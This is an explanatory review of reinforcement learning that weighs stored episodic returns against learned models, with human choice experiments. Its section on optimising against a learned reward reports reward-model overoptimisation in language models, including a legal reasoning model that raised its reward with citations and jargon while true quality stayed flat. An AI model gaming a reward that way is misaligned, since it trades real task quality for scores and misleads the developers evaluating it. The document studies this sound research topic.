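A learner that stores its records can make the same trade by averaging only the latest 19, which would bring the estimate below 0.5 after ten failures. Unlike a running average, it can also use all its records while the old and new ones agree, and switch to the recent ones when they start to differ. But it will sometimes mistake a run of bad luck for a change and throw away good evidence.

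A model becomes outdated in the same way. If it counts every outcome equally, it also needs 100 failures to lower the option's estimated reward to 0.5, and giving less weight to old outcomes makes its estimates noisier.

Stored returns can become outdated even in a fixed environment, because the learner's behavior changes. *Solving Continuous Control with Episodic Memory* (2021) compared stored returns with the true returns of the current policy every 5,000 steps of a 100,000-step training run. The stored returns were too low because they came from earlier, worse policies, but they were more realistic than the estimates of a neural network trained in the usual way, which were too high. The program therefore used the stored returns to train its own network, which reduced the overestimation.

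Zhao and Lai's method has a related difficulty when the program learns while it acts. It calculates the value of each transition only once in this case, and the early values are poor because the store was nearly empty. They therefore ignore the oldest records. With a discount factor of 0.99 and two dimensions, the best setting in their analysis uses only the most recent 0.8 per cent of the records. The bound on the data needed is 100 times as high as for the version that keeps all the records and recalculates their values.

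### Options that the learner stops trying

A learner can correct an outdated or unlucky estimate only if it keeps getting new outcomes. Suppose a learner can push the lever or take a certain reward of 0.5, and it pushes as long as its average reward from pushing is at least 0.5. One learner in five gets nothing from its first push, estimates the lever's value at 0 and never pushes it again. Another one in 20 stops later, after an unlucky run. A quarter of the learners therefore end up taking 0.5 on every trial, which is 0.3 less than they would average by pushing. The rest keep pushing, and their estimates approach the true average of 0.8. Across all learners, the average final estimate is only about 0.62.

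The learner corrects overestimates by acting on them. If a lever is worth 0.3 on average but gives a reward on the first push, the learner pushes it again and soon finds that it is worth less than the first push suggested.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* explains that the name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Denrell and March showed that any process that repeats successful actions is biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias affects risky and novel options in particular. A risky option produces very bad outcomes more often than a safe one with the same average, so the learner is more likely to abandon it. A learner can therefore come to avoid risky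 options even if it has no dislike of risk.

The bias remains even if the learner doesn't abandon the option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. The outcomes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners end up with a negative average. This happens because later outcomes dilute a positive early average more than a negative one. An early average of 1 becomes 2/12, or 0.17, in expectation after ten more outcomes, while an early average of −1 becomes −2/3 in expectation after one more.

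Denrell proved that the bias also affects running averages that give more weight to recent outcomes. A Bayesian learner, which starts with correct beliefs about how much options vary and updates them by the rules of probability, has no bias on average. But if outcomes and prior beliefs are both normally distributed, more than half of these learners still end up with an estimate below the average value of all possible options. In all these cases, the estimates become accurate in the long run if the learner keeps sampling.

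It might seem that the favoured option's average would at least be too high. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that every option's average is too low or correct in expectation, including the best one's. They assume that a higher average never makes the learner less likely to choose an option, and that the results of one option don't affect how the learner chooses among the others. In their simplest case, the learner tries two options once each and then tries the one that did better, with ties going to the first. The bias of the first option is

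−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two probabilities of a reward of 1. If the first option is the lever and the second pays half the time, the average for the lever is 0.76 in expectation instead of 0.8, after only three trials.

In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022) study a learner that keeps a running average of the rewards from each of two options. The safe option always pays 1, and the risky option pays 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1. The learner has a step size α and a setting β for how strongly it favours the option with the higher estimate, where β = 0 means that it chooses at random. In the long run, it prefers the safe option, which pays less on average, whenever α(β + 1) is greater than 2. With β = 9, for example, this happens at any step size above 0.2.

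A model-based learner can also wrongly give up on an action after one failure. If its only record of pushing a lever is a failure, its model predicts a reward of 0, and all its plans avoid the lever. It can overcome this if it assumes that levers work alike and has seen other levers produce rewards, but a memory-based learner that retrieves records by similarity can benefit from the same assumption.

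The simplest remedy is to choose at random now and then. If the learner in the example pushes on 1 per cent of trials after an initial failure, it gets a reward after 125 trials on average. Its average then rises to 0.5, and it starts pushing regularly again. If the lever turns out to be worthless, the learner loses an average of 0.005 per trial for as long as it keeps making those pushes. *Model-Free Episodic Control* reports that making more than one random move in 200 was less beneficial, because it interfered with repeating what had worked.

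A more selective method adds a bonus to the estimates of options the learner has rarely tried. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, this quickly reduced the bias in the best option's average to zero. The bias levelled off when the learner always chose the option with the highest average, because the learner sometimes stayed with a worse option. Under both methods, the averages of inferior options could remain too low. This does little harm to the learner's choices, but it misleads anyone who uses the learner's records to estimate the value of those options. Averages from a separate set of outcomes that never influences the choices are unbiased, but this requires collecting additional outcomes.

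Denrell and March found that slower learning, less precise learning and less reliable recall all reduce the hot stove effect. Perfect recall of a bad outcome is a disadvantage if it keeps the learner from ever trying that option again. But they also make the learner more likely to persist with options that really are poor. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier found that learners who update in small steps also take longer to reach the right preference, often longer than the 150 trials simulated. In their group simulations, moderate copying of the most common choice helped because it led individuals to sample the risky option again.

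The evidence on people is mixed. Denrell's web page *Hot Stove Effect* cites research in which people took fewer risks as they gained experience, which would be expected if they become more likely over time to have had at least one bad outcome. But Biele, Erev and Ert found in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems* that the typical participant did not become risk averse when payoffs changed over time.

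*Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* describes an experiment in which options gradually became better or worse. Participants who saw only the outcomes of their own choices later picked the better option 67 per cent of the time after a decline and 44 per cent after an improvement. Others also saw the outcome of the option they had not chosen, so they could see changes even in an option they were avoiding. The gap was smaller for them, at 64 and 52 per cent. Missing information therefore seems to explain only part of people's slowness to notice improvements.

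Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, tested whether a false first impression lasts. Participants drew balls from two bags with identical contents. A computer made the first 16 draws, 12 from one bag and four from the other, with the same mix of colours from each. People tend to associate the more frequent bag with the more frequent colour, although nothing in the draws supports this. Participants then chose freely. When one colour won money and the other had no effect, the researchers found no lasting bias. When one colour lost money and the other had no effect, participants' choices and their later estimates both showed signs of bias. The bias may therefore be stronger when people are trying to avoid harm than when they are seeking gains.

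### Different situations with the same record

Suppose the lever gives a reward of 1 when a lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark, and the lamp is lit half the time. If the learner records the rewards but not whether the lamp was lit, the average of its records approaches 0.5. More records make this average steadier, but as a prediction it is still wrong by 0.5 on every push. The average also depends on when the learner pushed the lever. If the lamp is later lit nine times out of ten, the average reward rises to 0.9, but the old records still give a prediction of 0.5.

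A running average and a model made of counts fail in the same way if they use the same description of the situation. Full records that include the lamp let the learner separate the two cases later, which is the advantage McCallum saw in raw records.

Recording more details isn't enough to make predictions accurate if the learner treats each combination of details as a separate situation. Ten on-or-off details produce 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 records would average about one per combination. The learner avoids the bias from merging situations but again predicts from single outcomes.

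The same choice arises in programs that compare compressed pictures. *Learning From Failures* (2026), a paper on robot control, points out that random projections don't preserve similarity in meaning. Programs that use them can accept only very close matches, which limits how much relevant experience they can reuse.

*Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* instead builds each key from everything the learner has seen and done so far in the episode. A neural network learns to produce keys from which it can reconstruct earlier observations, even when its cue is noisy. Two rooms that look the same can then have different keys if the learner reached them by different routes. However, this adds another network that must be trained before the keys become useful.

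Merging situations can also stop the learner from gathering the evidence it needs to separate them. Rich and Gureckis show in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that people who attend to only some features can develop a lasting bias similar to the hot stove effect. For example, a learner that notices only the colour of doors and gets a bad result behind a small red one may avoid all red doors and never discover that the large red ones give high rewards.

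### When the store is full

In Zhao and Lai's proof, the number of neighbours grows without limit, so the number of stored records has to grow too. If the number of records is fixed, the error eventually stops shrinking. For example, a learner that keeps only its latest 100 lever pushes has a typical chance error of 0.04, however much more experience it gets.

A running average and a table of counts need no extra storage for repeated visits to the same state. They work in a continuous state space only if it is first divided into a finite number of regions. Shah and Xie's method does this by keeping averages at the points of a grid, and it discards each observation after use. A smaller error requires a finer grid, and in two dimensions halving the spacing takes four times as many points. Under their bound, halving the error in two dimensions takes 32 times as much data, compared with 16 times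 under Zhao and Lai's. Zhao and Lai attribute the difference to the fact that Shah and Xie's method discards its samples after each round.

A learner that keeps separate records has to decide which ones to delete. *Memory-Efficient Episodic Control Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Online k-means* (2019) compares three rules, which delete the least recently used record, the one with the lowest return, or the one whose return was predicted best. The last rule leaves space for surprising experiences, which may be more useful to learn from.

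That program uses the rules to choose which situations to forget. If a store holds several outcomes of the same choice, two of the rules would distort their average. Suppose the learner has pushed the lever ten times, eight pushes paid, and it has room for only five records. Deleting the lowest returns leaves five payments and an estimate of 1, the same error as keeping the highest return. Deleting the best-predicted outcomes lowers the estimate at first. When the estimate is 0.8, a payment differs from it by 0.2 and a failure by 0.8, so the learner deletes payments. If the estimate falls below 0.5, failures become the better-predicted outcomes and the learner deletes them instead. If the learner keeps recalculating, the estimate will therefore tend to stay near 0.5.

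Deleting the oldest record avoids both distortions because the choice of which record to delete doesn't depend on the outcome. It also removes outdated rewards, though it may discard the only record of a rare event. It can also end the hot stove effect. For example, a learner might keep its latest 100 records across all options and try any option for which it has none. If its first push of the lever failed, it forgets the failure after 100 more choices and pushes again. If the lever is worthless, the learner wastes about one trial in every hundred.

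## When does modelling rewards work better than remembering them?

Records and models both tend to improve with experience, but choosing an action with a model takes much more computation. Lengyel and Dayan argued in 2007 that the brain therefore has a use for episodic control, as a third way of choosing actions alongside planning and habit. They suggested that a learner with little experience of a complicated environment may do better to repeat what worked before than to plan with a model it has barely begun to learn.

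### Stored successes against a noisy planner

The tests used simulated tasks shaped like trees, where each action can lead to several states. After two moves, the learner reaches an end point and receives a reward. The average reward varies between end points with a standard deviation of 5, and the reward on each visit varies around that end point's average with a standard deviation of 1.

One planner calculated the best action from its experience without computational errors. Another used the same method, but Lengyel and Dayan added random noise to its estimates to represent the mistakes of someone who can't keep the whole tree in mind. The episodic learner stored each sequence of actions that led to a better reward than it would have expected before learning anything. Whenever it met a state from a stored sequence, it repeated the action it had taken there. If several sequences included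 that state, it followed the one with the highest reward.

With little experience, the episodic learner collected more reward than the noisy planner. The planner overtook it later because the episodic learner barely improved with further experience. The episodic learner's lead lasted longer when each action could lead to more states.

Noise does the most damage early because a careful planner with little evidence rates all actions as nearly equal. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 2 affects each of its estimates for two actions. The noise reverses their order 4 per cent of the time if the estimates would otherwise differ by 5, and 36 per cent of the time if they would differ by 1.

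The early advantage of memory depends entirely on this noise, because no method outperforms the planner without noise at any stage. Lengyel and Dayan chose the noise level by hand. A computer can search a two-move tree exactly, so the result matters mainly for people, animals and much larger problems. Lengyel and Dayan argue that even very little noise is nearly catastrophic for planning in complicated environments. But *Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?* compared the two approaches with similar amounts of computation and found that the model-based method learned at least as fast.

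Other features of the tasks favoured the episodic learner. About 96 per cent of the variation in rewards came from real differences between end points, so a high reward nearly always meant a good end point. If chance had played a larger part, following the highest reward would have misled the learner more often. States also could not recur within an episode, so the planner could not reuse what it learned about a state at several points in the same episode.

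The planner's later win depends just as much on the design, because the episodic learner was very simple. Lengyel and Dayan suggest that the episodic learner might do better if it could discard sequences that succeeded by luck. They also considered a learner that averages many similar episodes, but thought this psychologically implausible because people find it hard to recall several closely related memories without bias. A program can easily average many episodes, as kernel-based methods do.

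### Wrong assumptions and accumulating errors

Even a planner that computes perfectly will make bad predictions if its model has the wrong form. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 on every second push and nothing on the others. A model with a fixed chance of reward will settle on 0.5 and be wrong by 0.5 on every push, however long it learns. A learner that stores each outcome together with the previous one can predict perfectly after a few pushes. So can a model whose state includes the last outcome, but someone has to know to include it.

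Small errors are also a problem when a model predicts many steps ahead, because each prediction becomes the input to the next one. Suppose a model adds an error of ε at each step, and the environment multiplies any existing error by L. After n steps, the error is

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

If the model predicts a ball's position and ε is 0.01, the errors are as follows.

| Effect of the environment on existing errors | Error after 5 steps | Error after 20 steps |
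|---|---|---|
| Shrinks them (L = 0.8), as when a ball settles in a bowl | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Leaves them unchanged (L = 1) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Enlarges them (L = 1.2), as when a ball rolls off a ridge | 0.07 | 1.87 |

*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) tested several learned models for robot control by feeding them 100 steps of recorded actions and comparing their predictions with what had really happened. One type of model began to deviate substantially after 50 steps in several recordings, and by step 100 its predictions were severely corrupted in all three recordings from the longest tasks. A model trained to withstand its own errors did better. Within the range tested, policies also improved when that model generated longer sequences, possibly because more of the sequences ended in success and so provided a reward to learn from.

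Researchers have found several ways to limit the build-up of errors. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses 100 models together, where an earlier method used five, and normalises the signals inside each network. In experiments in the 2026 text *Reinforcement Learning*, policies got worse as one-step models simulated further ahead, up to five steps. A model that predicts a whole sequence at once does not feed its own errors back in.

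Looking only a few steps ahead also limits the errors, but planning can then fail because the target is too far away. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) studied simulated robot arms whose planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought the arm closest to a target. When they replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, success still fell from 92 to 41 per cent as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. The learned model achieved 40 per cent at the longer distance, so prediction errors made almost no difference there.

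Alrasheed and colleagues attribute the failure to using distance as the measure of progress. For example, a robot may have to move its gripper away from the target position before it can grasp an object, and a short search will reject that move. For distant goals, planning once and then acting without feedback succeeded in 23 per cent of episodes. Replanning from new observations raised this to 30 per cent, and looking as far ahead as the goal raised it to 47 per cent, even though errors accumulated.

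A stored return already includes the rewards that came after a detour, so a learner can look a few steps ahead with a model and use stored returns to judge the states it would reach.

### When the planner finds the model's mistakes

A model can be accurate for most plans and still lead a planner to choose badly. Suppose a planner generates plans at random and picks the one with the highest predicted return. The model predicts 99 per cent of plans exactly, and their returns are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1 per cent return 0, but the model predicts 2. The model's average error across plans is only 0.02, but the planner picks a plan that returns 0 whenever it generates one.

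| Plans compared | Average predicted return of the chosen plan | Average actual return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.63 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

A planner that compares only a few plans finds better ones by searching more widely, but a search over many plans almost always includes one whose reward the model overestimates, and the planner chooses it.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in published models that predict compressed descriptions of camera images. Their main planner generates 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal. It then generates 300 more sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. In a task where the program had to move through a door between two rooms, the planner's success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds.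 It fell to 39 per cent after 30 rounds and 28 per cent after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8 per cent, so a long search is often harmless. But the model's predictions don't show when it is harmful. In the two-room task, the predicted distance was barely better than chance at distinguishing failed plans from successful ones.

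Restricting the planner to actions in the range of the training data helped in the two-room task but not in one where a robot arm moved a cube, because those plans combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly. Tian and colleagues instead trained a small network to infer the program's actions from the predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions didn't match. This raised success in the two-room task from 39 to 76 per cent. The model's mistakes in that task came from training data whose position labels didn't match the images, and retraining it on corrected labels gave 82 per cent.

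Another remedy is to have the model choose among a few sensible proposals. *CriticJEPA* (Alrasheed et al., 2026) describes world models as "better critics than optimizers". In its experiments, a separate robot-control program proposed eight actions and the world model chose one, which raised success from 65 to 77 per cent. A further approach, described in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), is to correct the model's errors by retraining it on the actual results of the planner's choices.

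A memory-based learner can also overrate actions, especially if it keeps only the highest return. But a weighted average of stored returns can't exceed the highest of them, whereas a neural-network model's predictions have no such limit unless its designers impose one.

### Optimising against a learned reward

Language-model developers face a similar problem even when they don't need to predict how actions change a situation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted rewards. If they optimise the predicted reward too hard, it keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls.

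Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimised responses against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n responses and picking the one with the highest predicted reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the choice of responses has moved from the original model's, the gain in true reward followed

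- d(α − βd) for picking the best of n
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. With the best of n, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on true reward as stopping early.

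*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the responses.

However, true reward doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount, which doesn't change which response wins. It also describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, which found that true reward can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, depending on the conditions. If true reward and error are independent and normally distributed, true reward keeps rising but by less than predicted. With equal variances, half of the predicted gain is real.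 Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that the decline they saw required some other kind of error.

How hard to optimise depends on how much data the reward model has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified setting the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt. Once K reaches about log(pM), further optimisation can add little and risks making the responses worse. If p is 1 and K isn't the limiting factor, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the maximum gain only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

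Aouad and colleagues then trained reward models on M comparisons labelled by a much larger reward model, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They used each trained model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses, and the highest true reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, this form explained 99 per cent of the variation, compared with 57 per cent for growth in proportion to M. They have not yet tested the rule with human judges or by training a language model.

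*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that reward models do better on validation tests when they reason before giving a score, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers train a language model to maximise those scores. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the one before.

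A poorly designed reward can be useless from the beginning. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model learned to produce more citations and legal jargon, which its reward encouraged. That reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed close to zero.

### Which approach suits which problem

Even with little data, models can work better than memory for computer programs, although Lengyel and Dayan's results suggest that memory is best in that case. On the Atari 100K benchmark, for example, the programs with the highest scores use models. These programs have enough computing power for the calculations that Lengyel and Dayan assumed a person would get wrong. Memory has its clearest early advantage when planning is unreliable and the learner can repeat a success exactly, as in Atari games without randomness.

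When outcomes depend on chance, a model can pool evidence from different episodes, but noisy observations can make the model harder to learn. In *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls*, Hung Le and colleagues tested programs on Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to climb a hill. Half the time, they showed the program the car's old position instead of its new one. A program showed no sign of learning when its network was trained to predict the next observation, but it succeeded when the network was trained to recall earlier observations instead.

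If the goal changes, a model or a store of separate transitions works much better than stored returns, as in the broken lever example.

In longer tasks, a model's errors accumulate over more steps and a planner has more branches to search. A stored return avoids both problems, but it depends on more chance events and later actions as the task gets longer.

Choosing an action nearly always takes less computation with memory than with a model. The planner that Tian and colleagues tested compares 9,000 sequences of actions for each plan, and its model makes five predictions per sequence, or 45,000 in all. An episodic learner searches its store once for each available action.

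### Looking one step ahead in memory

A learner can combine the approaches by using a model for the next step and memory for everything after it. Le and colleagues' Model-Based Episodic Control does this. The keys in its store are summaries of the episode so far, each with the return that followed. To judge an action, it predicts the summary that would result from taking it, looks up similar summaries and computes

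Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γV̂(τ′)

where r̂ is the predicted immediate reward, τ′ is the predicted summary and V̂ is the value retrieved from memory. Because the store doesn't keep separate values for each action, the program can judge an action it has never taken in that situation, provided its prediction of the new summary is good. It predicts only one step ahead, which gives errors little room to accumulate.

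The full version, called MBEC++, adds this estimate to one from a Deep Q-Network:

Q_total = f × Q_memory + Q_network

A third network sets f between 0 and 1 based on the episode so far. It learns by reducing the error of the combined estimate.

Le and colleagues tested the program on Cart Pole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, with random errors in the rewards. MBEC++ was the only program to solve the task completely within 10,000 steps. It relied mostly on memory at first and on the network later. Versions with a fixed f failed to solve the task within that limit. In the Atari game River Raid, the learned f gave an average score of nearly 7,000, while the best fixed f gave less than 3,000. The memory component performed badly on its own in the noisy control tasks, so combining it with the network accounted for much of the success.

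After 10 million frames of 57 Atari games, MBEC++ had a median score of 117 per cent of human performance, more than twice the scores of neural episodic control and model-free episodic control. Le and colleagues ran most of the games only once and took the other programs' scores from earlier papers, so the exact gap is uncertain. MBEC++ outscored DreamerV2, which learns inside a much more elaborate model, in three of six games.

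### Trusting the less uncertain estimate

MBEC++ learns how much to rely on memory by trial and error. A learner could instead estimate how uncertain each prediction is and use the more reliable one. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, note that psychologists have long believed in at least two systems for controlling action. In another paper that year, they proposed that the brain uses either planning or habit, whichever is less uncertain.

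Suppose that after n experiences a habit's estimate has an error variance of 1/n, because the habit learns slowly but takes no effort to use. The planner's estimate has an error variance of 0.04 + 0.16/n, because the planner learns faster but always makes some computational errors. The planner is more reliable until n reaches 21, and the habit is more reliable after that. Lengyel and Dayan add an earlier stage in which the learner relies on memories of single episodes, but they say it is unclear how the brain would decide when to use this third system.

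A learner can also combine the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. If a planner predicts 0.8 with a variance of 0.04 and memory predicts 0.5 with a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the combined prediction is 0.56. If the errors are independent, the combined variance is 0.008, lower than the variance of either prediction alone. But predictions learned from the same experience tend to share errors, so the improvement is usually smaller.

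Both rules depend on good estimates of uncertainty. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes programs that train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. But a search can find plans that look familiar and still fail. In two tasks, Tian and colleagues tested measures of how unusual a predicted future was, and none reliably identified the failed plans.

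### Planners with limited memory

Models take up memory too, so a learner may have to decide which parts of the environment to model. In *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning*, Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026) simulated a planner that could track only a few transitions in a tree. For actions it wasn't tracking, it used running averages of past returns. The reward stayed in one place for 200 episodes and then moved.

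One experiment compared two planners with limited memory. The first tracked the transitions that had led to reward, and the second tracked those nearest the start of the tree. In a two-move tree with room for four transitions, the first planner did better while the reward stayed in place. After the reward moved, the second did better for about 25 episodes because it had already learned how to reach the part of the tree that now held the reward. With room for six transitions, the two performed equally well.

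The simulation made the change easier to handle than usual. When the reward moved, Farrell and Toyoizumi reset the running averages to zero and erased the planner's record of which transitions had led to reward. Usually, a learner would first have to notice that its old estimates were wrong.

The planner also underestimated actions when it tracked only some of their possible results, because it assumed that the others led to no reward. If an action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.7 and a state worth 0.5 with probability 0.3, its true value is 0.85. A planner that tracks only the more likely result would estimate 0.7 and might choose a safe action worth 0.8 instead. Farrell and Toyoizumi suggest looking for better ways to combine the two kinds of estimate. One possibility would be to use a running average for the missing results too, instead of assuming they are worth nothing.

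## Do people predict reward from individual remembered outcomes?

Simulated learners show what a brain could gain from memory or planning, but not what people do. Psychologists have usually explained repeated choices by assuming that people keep running averages of reward. Experiments now give good evidence that a single remembered outcome can also change a choice. It is less clear how often this happens, and two recent analyses give reasons to doubt that people keep running averages at all.

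### Drawing outcomes instead of averaging them

A running average with step size η gives the latest outcome a weight of η, the one before it a weight of η(1 − η), and so on. A sampling learner keeps the separate outcomes and uses the same numbers as probabilities. At each choice it draws one past outcome of each option, with

P(outcome from i choices ago) = η(1 − η)ⁱ⁻¹

and treats that outcome as its prediction. If it draws many outcomes and averages them, the result approaches the running average. A single draw gives the same prediction on average but varies from one choice to the next.

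Suppose η is 0.5 and every estimate starts at 50 points. One machine gave 50 points twice, and another gave 100 and then 25. Both have a running average of 50, so an averaging learner would choose a certain 60 points over either machine. A learner that draws one remembered outcome would also always reject the first machine. But it would draw the second machine's 100 points on a quarter of its choices, and would then pick that machine. Its choices therefore depend on the spread and order of the outcomes, even when the running average is the same.

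Old outcomes also affect the two learners differently. A reward of 100 from ten choices ago adds only 0.1 points to the running average. The sampling learner draws that reward on about one choice in a thousand, and then predicts 100.

The number of draws matters most when large rewards are rare. Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 12 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The risky option is better, with an average reward of 1.2. A learner with a long history, who is equally likely to draw any past outcome, chooses as follows.

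| Outcomes drawn from the risky option | Share of choices that are risky |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 61% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

People who learn from experience also tend to choose as if rare events were less likely than they are. One explanation is that they rely on small samples of past outcomes, but a running average with a large step size can produce the same behaviour, because the last rare win soon loses most of its weight. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, note that studies of overall choice rates supported reliance on small samples, while studies of individual decisions supported strong recency. In the data they re-analysed, random sampling predicted both overall choice rates and individual decisions better than a weighted average did.

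People may not sample at random, however. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* reports that after a risky choice produces a rare large reward, people are quite likely to take the risk again on the next trial. On the trial after that, the probability falls to its lowest point, then rises for about 15 trials and falls again, whereas a running average would predict a steady decline.

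In *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015) propose that people look for patterns by recalling what happened after similar sequences of outcomes. McCallum's nearest sequence memory works in much the same way. Rare wins seldom come in quick succession, so a person who recalls what happened after earlier wins will mostly remember losses.

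### Slot machines and tickets

*Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans* (Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues, 2017) compared sampling with averaging in an experiment where averaging should work well. Twenty people made 300 choices among four slot machines that paid 0 to 100 points. Each machine's average payoff changed gradually. The sampling and averaging models had the same number of adjustable settings and the same rule for turning predictions into choices.

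The model that drew one outcome per machine fitted the choices of each of the 20 people better, and drawing more outcomes did not improve the fit. The mean log Bayes factor, which measures the evidence for one model over another, was 8.9 in favour of this sampling model. Over 300 choices, that is a small advantage, roughly equivalent to giving each observed choice a 3 per cent higher probability, such as 0.62 instead of 0.60. The sampling model also accounted better for reward-related brain activity in the 14 people who were scanned.

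These data can't show which outcome a person remembered on each trial, so Bornstein and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they controlled the reminders. Participants made 130 choices between two machines that each paid $5 or −$5. The chance of winning drifted between 30 and 70 per cent. Every choice produced a "ticket" with a photograph of a different everyday object. Occasionally, participants saw a photograph and said whether it was from one of their tickets. The old photographs came from 39 trials earlier on average, long enough for the original reward to have almost no effect on a running average.

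Participants were more likely to choose a machine after being reminded of a win from it, and less likely after being reminded of a loss. The effect was about as large as that of a reward received two or three trials earlier. The analysis separated the effect of the reward they were reminded of from that of the choice, so the result was not just a tendency to repeat whatever choice came to mind. The sampling model fitted 19 of the 21 participants better than a running average did.

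The reminders are stronger evidence than the model comparison because the experimenters chose which memories to bring back. But participants knew that remembering each ticket's machine and value would affect their pay, and the researchers suggested a way to memorise them. The experiment shows that memories of individual outcomes can influence choices, but not how often people use such memories without this encouragement.

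It also doesn't show that people compute their prediction at the moment of choice. People could instead update a running average when reminded of an outcome, much as a program updates its estimates by replaying stored transitions. Bornstein and colleagues tested models of this kind on the ticket data, with inconclusive results.

Other evidence comes from people's memory errors. In Murty et al. (2016), participants saw each lottery once, learned its value, and later chose whether to play it again. They preferred the lotteries that had paid more, but only when they correctly remembered the value. Wang, Feng and Bornstein (2021) point out in *Mixing memory and desire* that memory might not have guided these choices. An unexpectedly large reward might separately improve memory and make people want to play again.

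### When averages are unreliable

A person who can use both an average and a single memory should rely more on the memory when the average is uncertain. *Uncertainty alters the balance between incremental learning and episodic memory* (Nicholas, Daw and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a card game. On each trial, participants chose between a card from a purple deck and one from an orange deck. At any time, one deck paid 63 cents on average and the other paid 37 cents on average. The decks swapped roles every 10 trials on average in one half of the game and every 20 in the other.

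Each card also showed an object. If a participant chose the card, the object could reappear once, 9 to 30 trials later, and would be worth the same amount. A participant who remembered that an object was worth 80 cents therefore had reason to choose it, even from the unlucky deck. The researchers focused on trials where the object's past value and the deck's luck favored different choices.

The 254 people in the final sample followed the object's value more often when the decks swapped frequently. The difference was small, with odds about 10 per cent higher (95 per cent interval 2 to 18 per cent). Someone who followed the object's value half the time in the stable condition would do so about 52 per cent of the time in the changeable one.

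The researchers also estimated how uncertain each person was about the decks on each trial. Uncertainty rose after a swap and fell as the person saw new outcomes. In their model of the choices, the deck's value had a weight of 0.50 and the remembered object's value had a weight of 0.15. The object's weight rose by about 0.07 for each standard deviation of uncertainty. Uncertainty when the person first saw the object had no detectable effect on how much they later relied on its value, so the shift toward remembered values seems to occur at the time of choice.

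Choices that followed the object took about 38 milliseconds longer, which is consistent with the time needed to retrieve a memory. People with better memory for the objects relied more on them and less on the decks. This trade-off makes sense only because people's memories are also unreliable. A person with perfect memory would have no reason to ignore a familiar object, however reliable the deck averages were.

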